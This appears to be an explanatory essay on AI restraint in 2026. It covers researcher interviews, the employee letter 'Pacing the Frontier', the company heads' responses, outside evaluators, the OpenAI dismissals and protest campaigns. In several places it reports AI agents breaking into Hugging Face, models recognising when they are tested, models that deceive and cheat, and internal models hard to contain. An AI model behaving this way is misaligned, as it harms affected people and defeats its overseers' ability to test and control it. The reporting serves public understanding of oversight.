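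Five or six months later, 51% reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. A conversation with someone from outside the field can therefore influence researchers, although Field's short text on AI safety had no clear effect. Talking takes longer, and it lets the outsider answer a researcher's particular objection.

These figures probably overstate the effect. The researchers had agreed to a long conversation about the subject, and people may be polite to an interviewer who writes to ask whether the interview mattered. There was also no comparison group, and language models improved quickly in 2022, so some of the 97 would have changed their minds anyway. Even where the effect lasted, the researchers may not have become more worried.

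The interviews partly support both Bensinger and Habryka. About a quarter of the researchers had never heard of AI safety, and more than half had never heard of AI alignment, the effort to make systems do what people intend. This fits Bensinger's view that the news was spreading slowly. But more than three times as many people reported a change in belief as reported a change at work. Habryka would expect that, because a new belief has few drawbacks until somebody acts on it. Many of those who didn't want to work on alignment said that it wasn't their problem or that they had other priorities. These answers don't rule out a fear of looking silly, which few people would admit to an interviewer.

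### The cost of building separate institutions

People who could not get a hearing in universities set up their own organisations, funders and places to publish. This solved their immediate problem, but the journalist Celia Ford argues in Transformer that it also deprived them of outside criticism. Many safety researchers post first on LessWrong or publish without formal review. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual machine learning venues, they said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write papers for those venues, or were too busy.

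The money also comes from a small circle. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which makes the criticism somewhat more credible, since publishing it doesn't obviously serve Transformer's interests. Funders, researchers and company staff often live in the same few neighbourhoods, and some share houses or are couples. Ford worries that a group like this can mistake its shared opinions for the truth. She cites researchers who compare current work on scheming AI with ape language studies from 50 years ago, in which scientists badly wanted to find language and read too much into what the animals did.

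The AI safety community also draws boundaries between insiders and outsiders. To join the Alignment Forum, its more selective place for discussion, researchers have to earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. The community is also considerably separated from neighbouring fields such as AI ethics, which studies harms such as bias. *Closing the Gap*, by bradleclerc, summarises an analysis by Roytburg and Miller, who found that 83.1% of collaboration stays within one of these two fields. That figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, because researchers in most fields work mainly with one another. It is more worrying that 5% of papers account for 85% of the contact between the two groups, so the connection could disappear if a few people changed jobs.

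The main defence of skipping formal peer review is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Ordinary machine learning researchers also put their papers online before review, and some reviewers now use ChatGPT to do their reviews. Safety researchers therefore lose fairly little by skipping formal review, but they lose much more if nobody who disagrees with them reads their work carefully. A safety organisation could publish immediately and pay two sceptical academics to look for mistakes the following month.

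The separation also feeds back into status. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared academics' old suspicion of the safety community to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Academics who distrust the community don't review its work, and can then point out that it hasn't passed review. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* lists research papers among the four ways the community spreads its ideas, along with online forums and career advice, forecasting, and prizes. Papers are the only one of the four that most academics already know how to judge.

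### Has the concern become respectable?

In 2023 a reporter asked at a White House briefing whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone, and the press secretary laughed. That June, Nature published an editorial urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. By September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for slower development, and more than a thousand of their employees had signed a statement about it. The subject had become fashionable in universities too. Saphra called it a "super, super hot topic", and by late 2025 applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, had grown about twentyfold in three years.

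Better AI systems explain much of this change, since the arguments sound less strange to someone who has watched AI agents break into a company. But how quickly people joined in also fits Bensinger's account. Musk, Altman and Hassabis agreed with Amodei's essay within hours, which is too little time to change one's mind about the future of humanity, so they must already have held a similar view.

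Habryka's explanation also remains plausible. Signing the employees' statement did not commit anyone to leave their job or stop their own project. Researchers at these companies can now say that the work is very dangerous and keep doing it. Some have defensible reasons for staying, such as working on safety, but this is the pattern one would expect if admitting a danger has become much easier than acting on it. Speaking out may not be entirely safe. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, and they dispute its account of why.

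The new respect has gone mostly to insiders. The congresswoman who called for regulation in November pointed to warnings from the companies' own staff. MIRI had been giving a similar warning for more than twenty years, but it lacked the credibility that insiders gained by building systems that frightened people.

### When deference is reasonable

Nobody has time to check every claim, so people have to rely partly on reputation, which can be a fairly accurate guide. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, papers from prestigious institutions scored higher even when reviewers had no easy way to find the authors' names. On one of their measures, about 70% of the link between standing and ratings remained in those cases. Some reviewers may have guessed who wrote the papers, but reputation probably carries information about a paper's quality.

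A person's reputation is weaker evidence that they are right about questions it doesn't rest on. Someone who has trained large models for ten years is well worth believing about how those models fail, but has no record of predicting whether humanity will survive the next century. In the comparison of AI experts with expert forecasters, the two groups gave very different answers.

The most senior people in a discussion can also be the wrong ones to believe. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) recall the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after rubber seals failed in the cold. Engineers at the booster supplier had argued for hours against the launch, but NASA officials reacted with disdain and the company's managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

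Price and Connelly advise people to listen to experts, as far as they can identify them, and to be suspicious of themselves when they start to despise a messenger whose message they dislike. They admit that the Challenger case was unusually clear, because the engineers had designed the equipment they expected to fail. Nobody has built strong AI, so nobody has that kind of authority about it. Staff at frontier companies come close to having it for present systems, and their warnings about models they work on deserve a lot of weight.

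Because motives matter too, a warning that puts the speaker's job at risk is better evidence than a reassurance that protects it. Warnings from company leaders are harder to interpret, because some leaders go on to argue that their own company must therefore build the technology first, which Transformer calls safety-washing.

Deferring to experts is least reliable when the experts are deferring to one another. Krueger knew the arguments that advanced AI might seek power and resist shutdown before he entered the field, but he assumed that researchers must have good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, he concluded that their reasons were mainly cultural and historical.

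## Can people inside the companies push for restraint?

People who build frontier models have leverage that outside campaigners lack, because their employer needs their work. They also know about models and incidents that the company hasn't made public, and other researchers tend to believe them. But the company pays them, often in its own shares, and can fire them or enforce their confidentiality agreements. In 2026 well over a thousand employees signed a statement about pacing AI, and by September their companies' heads were going further than the statement had. The companies then let in more outside inspectors, but apart from OpenAI's short pauses, there is little sign that they slowed down.

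### Staff campaigns before 2026

Haydn Belfield, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, surveyed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and engineers in "Activism by the AI Community" (2020). He attributed the campaigns' successes to the workers' shared culture and to the bargaining power they had because companies were competing for a small number of skilled people. The shared culture matters because a manager can work around one engineer who refuses a task, but not easily around a whole team that refuses for the same reason. Belfield was uncertain about the prospects for more activism because it depended on both advantages lasting.

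The best-known of these campaigns concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's part in it, and about a dozen resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. The employees had a single demand that was unusually easy to meet, because Google needed nobody else's agreement and the contract was tiny by its standards. Even so, other contractors took on the work, and Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025. By then it had also become less tolerant of protest, and in 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins over a contract with the Israeli government.

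OpenAI's employees showed in November 2023 how much power a united staff can have. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The threat worked because nearly everybody joined in and because Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they didn't expect to lose much by leaving. Many also wanted to save a planned sale of their shares. Employees who want slower development are in a much weaker position. They are probably a minority, the obvious alternative employers are also racing to build strong AI, and succeeding could easily reduce the value of their shares.

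A refusal at one company also creates an opening for its rivals. Early in 2026 the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for refusing to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged them to resist the same pressure, while both were reportedly negotiating to take Anthropic's place. A campaign inside a single company could not have addressed the risk of a rival stepping in.

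### Shares and secrecy

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, later lead author of "AI 2027", refused, although he expected this to cost his family about 85% of its wealth. OpenAI gave up the practice after journalists exposed it, and Kokotajlo kept the shares. Most people would not have taken that risk, and the public can't know what those who signed would otherwise have said.

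The following month 13 current and former employees, nearly all from OpenAI, published an open letter. As the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported, they wanted protection from retaliation when they shared concerns about serious risks. They asked companies for four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risk
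- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body
- a culture that tolerates open criticism
- no retaliation against people who go public after other routes have failed

The signatories reasoned that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, whereas training a dangerous model may be legal. All the current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously.

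California's frontier AI law has since closed part of this gap, but it mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. An engineer on a training team who notices something alarming may have less protection. American labour law protects employees who organise over pay and working conditions, but it offers much less protection to those who object to what their company makes.

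People probably also stay quiet out of loyalty, and no law can do much about that. Many employees joined a company because they thought it was more careful than its rivals. Criticising it may weaken the company they trust most, so it is easier to complain about the race in general.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter of 28 July 2026, complains about the race in general but criticises no company. It warns that AI progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and notes that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

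The signers asked for the means to slow down later, not for anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to have one, with a third party's support, if the time came.

Many of the signers were senior, including Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. A copy of the list from the first evening has 1,134 signatures. The count was 1,224 a day later, and Willison (2026) gave it as 1,324 on 2 August. In September, *Why AI's own builders are suddenly begging you to slow down* (The News International, 2026) put it at roughly 1,400. About four fifths of the names were there on the first day, so the organisers had probably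 collected most of them privately beforehand.

Andrew Trask, founder of the nonprofit OpenMined, made an early tally by company, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Trask took the employee counts from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
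| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

These percentages are rough. LinkedIn's figures depend on what people write in their profiles, and the companies employ many salespeople and recruiters, a few of whom signed. The figure for Google DeepMind is the least reliable because the list usually gives the employer only as Google, so Trask seems to have divided the number of signers from all of Google by the staff of Google DeepMind alone. The true share is probably lower.

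The percentages also don't measure how worried each company's staff are. Anthropic employees were signing something their chief executive had already signed, while hardly anybody at SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed. On the first day's list, 267 people, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have disliked publicity, but signing evidently felt risky to some of the others, even though the letter was mild and had support from the top.

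The signers disagreed widely in their comments. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because careful planning would be better than improvising in a crisis. David Clyde, who trains models at OpenAI, feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want an indefinite ban.

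Some of the signers work on making models more capable. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the team that trains the base models behind Claude, wrote that the models were doing more of the work every month. Joseph did not know where this would stop and thought it prudent to be able to slow down. This at least partly answers the suspicion that only safety researchers have such concerns.

A letter like this can help even if the government ignores it. John Schulman, now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it would help create common knowledge that the world may need ways to coordinate. In a race where each side would stop if it trusted the others to, learning that a rival's chief scientist is also worried makes stopping somewhat less risky. But a signature shows what one person thinks, so companies can't treat it as a promise about what a rival will do.

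### Did the letter say too little?

Mowshowitz thought the letter's cautious wording was close to ideal. The organisers separated preparing to intervene from intervening, wrote "pace" instead of "pause", and avoided spelling out the worst dangers. People could therefore sign regardless of their views on the chance of extinction or when to act. He thought the organisers could not have said much more without losing important signatures.

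Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, called the letter decent "by the standards of 2024" but criticised its wording. The letter opens by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this is not guaranteed. Soares took this as a soft way of saying that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance of 90% or more. He said that if experts were this divided over the safety of a bridge, the authorities would close it, and its engineers would look bad if they began by praising the improved commute. He also thought the public would take "emerging risks" to mean models that occasionally hack another company, while some signers meant machines that replace humanity. In his view, the letter's talk of security measures and oversight made the problem sound manageable by normal methods, which he thought hopeless once AI was improving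 itself in earnest.

Soares suggested saying that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz strongly agreed with this version on the merits, but expected far fewer people to sign it if it included the word "stop".

The comments suggest that Mowshowitz was right about the signatures. Hadfield and Sawyer would probably have refused to sign anything much stronger, and Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called even this letter a "conflicted endorsement". But Soares was right that the wording didn't show what some signers believed. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, was among the first day's signers. Six weeks later he resigned and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, a view that readers couldn't have inferred from the letter.

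Whether the letter's cautious wording was a mistake depends on whether it led people to speak more plainly later. Many did so in September, though some might have done so anyway, because researchers were learning more about the break-in at Hugging Face throughout August. One clear drawback was that the letter asked nothing of the companies, so they could endorse it without changing anything. One of Mowshowitz's readers observed that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as in the campaign to bring Altman back, and doubted that this one would influence the US government. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, disagreed, saying that politicians know they don't understand the subject and that a public signal from credible people makes it politically safer for them to act.

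### September 2026

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the first striking statement that month. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted him on 6 September as believing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place. The July letter contained nothing so direct about the companies' own conduct.

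Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation two days later. He complained that neither company was acting responsibly (PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026) and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). His post had more than 115 million views within about a day.

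Coxon told a reporter for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares. That makes it hard to believe he was trying to raise the company's value, although he still owns shares in OpenAI. It is much less clear that he had seen anything outsiders hadn't. He said he had not known Anthropic to compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but worried about what pressure would lead it to do later. He did say, from his daily work, that models know when people are testing them and think about it. His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but only modest evidence about how Anthropic behaves.

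Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work, responded that he personally put the odds of the outcome Coxon feared at more than 10%. That estimate was not extraordinary, since 38% of researchers in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. But Hubinger gave his estimate publicly while working for a company that builds frontier models, whereas the conference authors surveyed were anonymous and may have had no connection with such models. Members of OpenAI's safety team were among those who said within days that they now supported slowing down.

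Amodei published his essay on 12 September, persuaded by two developments. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown that a large group of agents could act like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

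Amodei also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because he thought researchers could have done little with the time. Studying the models that existed then to learn about dangerous ones would, in his view, have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so there is now plenty to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable reply to the old objection that safety research has to wait for capable systems, but it does not explain why the companies should have reached those systems with so little time to spare.

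His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first.

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Evaluators don't slow AI development by themselves, and the steps that would depend on rivals and governments. Amodei estimates that a catastrophic attack could be possible as early as March 2027, which leaves very little time to negotiate an agreement among competing companies, let alone a treaty.

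The other company heads responded the same day. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Demis Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction but that the details needed working through. Of the three, only Altman made a specific promise, to give outside evaluators the same access.

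### What the companies did next

Altman also said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The evaluators Amodei had in mind would have their own offices, badges and company laptops. Each company could bring in such evaluators immediately and without the others, so whether they do is a fair test of how serious the heads of the companies were.

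Anthropic kept its promise, within limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said this information could help other developers go faster. Withholding it is a sensible precaution for anybody who wants slower progress, and it also protects Anthropic's lead. METR's agreement at least allowed it to say what kind of evidence was missing, so readers know which conclusions they are taking on trust.

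ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported the assessment's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as the year before. Researchers at METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to interpret the evidence, so the factor of two is not precise. The finding doesn't show that Amodei broke a promise, because he had never promised to slow down alone. But nearly two months after he wrote that companies must slow the pace, the best outside evidence suggested that his own company was developing AI faster than ever.

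OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it. Goodfire and Transluce will study the models and their training in other ways. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

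Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that Altman had not kept his promise, since evaluators who see selected materials for a particular study do not have an employee's access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the accord AI companies signed at the White House, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Still, Apollo's team will see training data and unreleased models that outsiders could not have examined a year earlier. The restriction on quoting employees is more worrying, because investigators often learn where to look by talking to staff.

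The most visible result of the summer's pressure is that outsiders can see more of what the companies do. Staff deserve some of the credit, but the incidents, an election campaign and threats of legislation also pressed the companies to be more open, and nobody can say how much the staff contributed.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gave both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

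The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Wang had signed the July letter, but that is unlikely to be the reason for Wang's dismissal, since hundreds of colleagues who also signed it kept their jobs.

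Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the messages are private. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and a researcher can break a reasonable rule with good intentions. OpenAI also kept working with METR, which is evidence against the idea that it punishes all contact with outside evaluators. But a company can welcome evaluators and still want strict control over what its staff tell them.

The dismissals may discourage other employees even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Someone who has noticed a gap in the monitoring and is considering telling METR now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute involving conversations with METR. Unless the rules are very clear, the safest course is to say nothing. OpenAI could reduce some of this discouragement by publishing exactly what its staff may tell an evaluator without asking permission. An evaluator could also refuse to work with any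 company that won't put such a rule in writing.

### Staff doubts about unreleased models

On 24 November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. By this account, both companies had models far more powerful than any available to the public, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others thought training should stop. Employees were also debating whether the companies should keep future frontier models internal.

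"Many" could mean thirty people or a thousand, and employees who talk to reporters are likely to be more worried than those who don't. The report is still a good example of why insiders matter, because outsiders can test a released model but wouldn't know to ask about one the company hasn't announced.

OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could delay releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back. Anthropic also said, correctly, that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a company that uses its best models only to build better ones might speed up recursive self-improvement out of public view. Employees who want restraint should therefore be careful about treating a cancelled release as a victory.

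### Are the warnings self-serving?

Some critics think the heads of AI companies call for restraint because it would help them. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei's essay made the case to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everybody would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

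The suspicion has a sound basis. If a new law required safety tests costing $50 million for every frontier model, a company with billions in revenue could easily afford them, but a start-up might have to give up. Musk also gave critics reason for doubt by signing the 2023 call for a six-month pause in the same month that he registered his own AI company.

But Amodei asks for nearly the opposite of what a company would want if it mainly sought protection from newcomers. Such a company would ask for one light federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields any company that complies from lawsuits. As Mowshowitz (2026) describes Amodei's proposals in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, states should be free to go further than federal law, and companies that obey the law should still be open to liability. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block the most advanced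 models if they prove unsafe, which could include its own. The company's interest is easier to see in its demand to stop selling the best chips to China, which would cost it nothing.

Sacks's dare is a weak test of the companies' sincerity, because both a cynical company and a frightened one that expected to lose the race by stopping alone would fail it. The companies have mostly failed it so far, since they have not slowed down for long without a law or an agreement. A better test is whether they support a particular bill once its restrictions would clearly cost them money.

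Another version of the charge is that warnings are advertising, on the reasoning that a product that might take over the world must be very powerful, so investors may want to own some of it. Warnings don't seem to have frightened investors away. Anthropic's sale of shares in November was the largest public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Revenue growth explains that better than the warnings do, but an executive can clearly warn of danger and get rich at the same time.

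But the advertising theory does not explain the staff's behavior well. Coxon gave up shares to make his warning, and wrote that it was "not a marketing stunt". People who answered anonymous surveys had nothing to sell. The warnings also gave politicians reasons to act against the companies, which a marketing department is unlikely to have planned. By September, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, though he may have had other reasons for waiting.

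Most of the worry therefore looks sincere. Each proposal still needs checking, because people who are sincerely afraid can easily persuade themselves that it is safest for their own company to lead.

### Does staying help the race?

A worried employee who stays may do harm in less obvious ways. Safety researchers make a company look responsible, which helps it recruit and win customers. Their work also makes models reliable enough to sell, and the revenue pays for the next model. Amodei unintentionally supports this criticism when he says that many people chose Anthropic because it was known for responsible practices. Their concern about safety gave a frontier company more skilled workers. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's "race to the top" draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better practices. He thinks even the best current practices are woefully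 inadequate, which makes this a bad trade-off.

In his November essay, Amodei replied that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He didn't say what would change his mind, so employees who joined because of this promise can't tell whether the company is getting closer to having to stop.

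The best argument for staying is that employees make the decisions during an incident. At OpenAI, a staff member has 30 minutes to decide whether a monitor's alarm is false. If everyone who takes the danger seriously has left, someone who doesn't will make that decision. Evaluators also need employees who are willing to explain what the documents leave out. If a government one day decides to slow AI down, it will want help from people who know how frontier training works. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who now works at Anthropic, was fairly pessimistic about achieving restraint but thought political will could change dramatically as AI began to transform the world. He wrote this in March, half a year before the events of September.

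This argument is strong for someone who runs the monitors but weak for someone who makes training cheaper, because that work speeds up the race and signing a letter does little to offset it. Swante Scholz of Google wrote beside his signature that he worried his company was contributing to race dynamics that make catastrophe much more likely. People in that position might reasonably ask to move to safety work before they consider resigning, since they would stop contributing to the race and the company would keep their knowledge.

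Leaving has advantages too. Coxon reached far more people in a day than he could have in years as an employee. But resignations will draw less attention if they become common, and former employees soon know little more than the rest of us about the newest models. An employee who is unsure whether to stay could write down now what would make them refuse a task or resign, and give a copy to a friend outside the company. People get used to things gradually, and the friend can point out when the employee has begun to accept something they had planned to refuse.

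Waiting for the perfect moment is risky because staff are likely to lose their bargaining power. If all 546 early signers at Anthropic resigned and replacements made up 90% of the loss, the company would lose about 1% of its work. The real loss would be much larger, since many of the signers are senior and a company can't quickly replace so many people. But Axios reported that Claude was already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by June 2026. Belfield traced the power of AI workers to the shortage of people who could do their jobs. The companies are now trying to automate those jobs, and if they succeed, a threat to walk out will matter much less.

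## Should groups outside the field campaign to halt it?

Employees can slow AI development because their companies need their work. Automation could take that power away, but outside campaigners never had it and instead try to influence voters, legislators and public opinion. Since 2023 they have asked for everything from a six-month pause in training the largest models to a permanent ban on strong AI. By late 2026 a great many people agreed that development should slow down, but no government had ordered a halt, and it is hard to find a training run that stopped because of a protest.

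### Why it might take outsiders

Campaigners lose little by upsetting frontier companies. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's separate American organisation, took a doctorate in evolutionary biology and then worked on animal welfare. No AI company can threaten her with the loss of shares or a promotion. But campaigners have careers in campaigning. PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, and a protest group whose leaders decided that the danger was small would have to close.

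Outsiders also bear the risk, so they should have a say in it. If a training run had a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected toll would be 80 million people, nearly all of whom had never heard of it. Most countries don't let a chemical company decide alone how much danger its neighbours should live with. But a right to a say doesn't entitle outsiders to a halt, and some of them might vote against one, such as a cancer patient who hopes for a drug designed by AI. A halt on new frontier models would leave the existing ones in use, and Sloan mentions that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, often says businesses and researchers could spend decades absorbing what is already available. The patient would then lose less from a halt, but might still not get the drug.

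The most practical reason to campaign is that only governments can bind every company. Persuading one careful company to stop does nothing about its rivals, while a law applies to all of them and also removes the antitrust problem. This reason holds even if campaigners are no wiser than researchers. They don't have to be outsiders either, since researchers can lobby governments too, as employees of the frontier companies did with their letter in July 2026.

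### From near-taboo to street protest

People who feared extinction from AI were slow to ask anyone to stop building it. Grace wrote in December 2022 that her circle had spent about fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, given up because it was too hard, and then dismissed the idea of getting people to stop as too ambitious. Some of them pictured sabotage or terrorism when they heard "slow down AI", and forgot about more ordinary methods such as lobbying companies to agree on when to pause. Others hated to sound like Luddites, or had friends at the companies. Grace tentatively supported at least some ways of slowing down.

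Three months later, in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute broke the taboo with an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the main developers refused. More than 30,000 people signed, according to The Guardian (2023).

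Yudkowsky thought this was far too little. In an essay for Time a week after the letter, he wrote "We need to shut it all down" and called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his proposal, states would track AI chips and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Many readers remembered only the airstrike, though he was describing how states might enforce a treaty.

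His institute, MIRI, changed its work to match, turning to advocacy in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT made officials much more willing to discuss extinction. MIRI (2024) explained in its end-of-year update that it had been scaling back its technical research since late 2020 because the work was going too slowly. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said it aimed to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It also worried that policymakers' habit of compromise would produce a watered-down law that might not prevent anything. The change of course is strong evidence of how MIRI rated its own research, but it isn't new evidence about the danger, which MIRI had always considered extreme.

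The next big statement drew signatories from much further outside the field. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, as well as Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 others signed after them.

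On 11 July 2026 hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*). The organiser, Michael Trazzi, had expected about 200 people from 13 groups (*Michael Trazzi's quick takes*). He also quoted Scott Alexander, who in 2015 had agreed that anyone demanding bans on AI research was an idiot. Alexander was now telling readers that about half the marchers would come from the AI safety community and half from groups that oppose data centres.

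Protests multiplied after that, though most were small. In August, police removed 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office after a two-hour occupation (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). In September, five days after Amodei's essay, about two dozen people rallied outside Dreamforce in San Francisco, by Torrez's count (2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). On 20 October, a new organisation called Irreplaceable held a walkout in 50 American cities and college campuses, and KQED reported about two dozen people in San Francisco (2026, *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*). About 90 people came to the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin on 1 November, by the organisers' own count (PauseAI Deutschland, 2026, *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel*). Later that month, hundreds of people in London walked from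 the BBC to Downing Street, according to Anadolu Ajansı (*İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*).

### What each group means by a halt

These campaigns often share speakers and slogans, but their demands differ in what would stop, who would stop it and when work could start again. Stop AI demands a permanent ban. The partners listed on Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, among them a nurses' union and the climate group Sunrise Movement, want the public rather than company heads to decide what happens to AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) asked every country to require licences, impose legal liability (including criminal liability for executives in serious cases), halt the most dangerous capabilities and exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements.

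| Campaign | What would stop | Who would act | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training of models stronger than GPT-4 | Companies, or governments if they refused | After six months or more |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | All large training runs | Governments worldwide | No set end |
| MIRI | Frontier AI development | Major powers | When people understand such systems far better and can secure them |
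| PauseAI | Dangerous frontier AI | Governments, by agreement | When people can build it safely and under democratic control |
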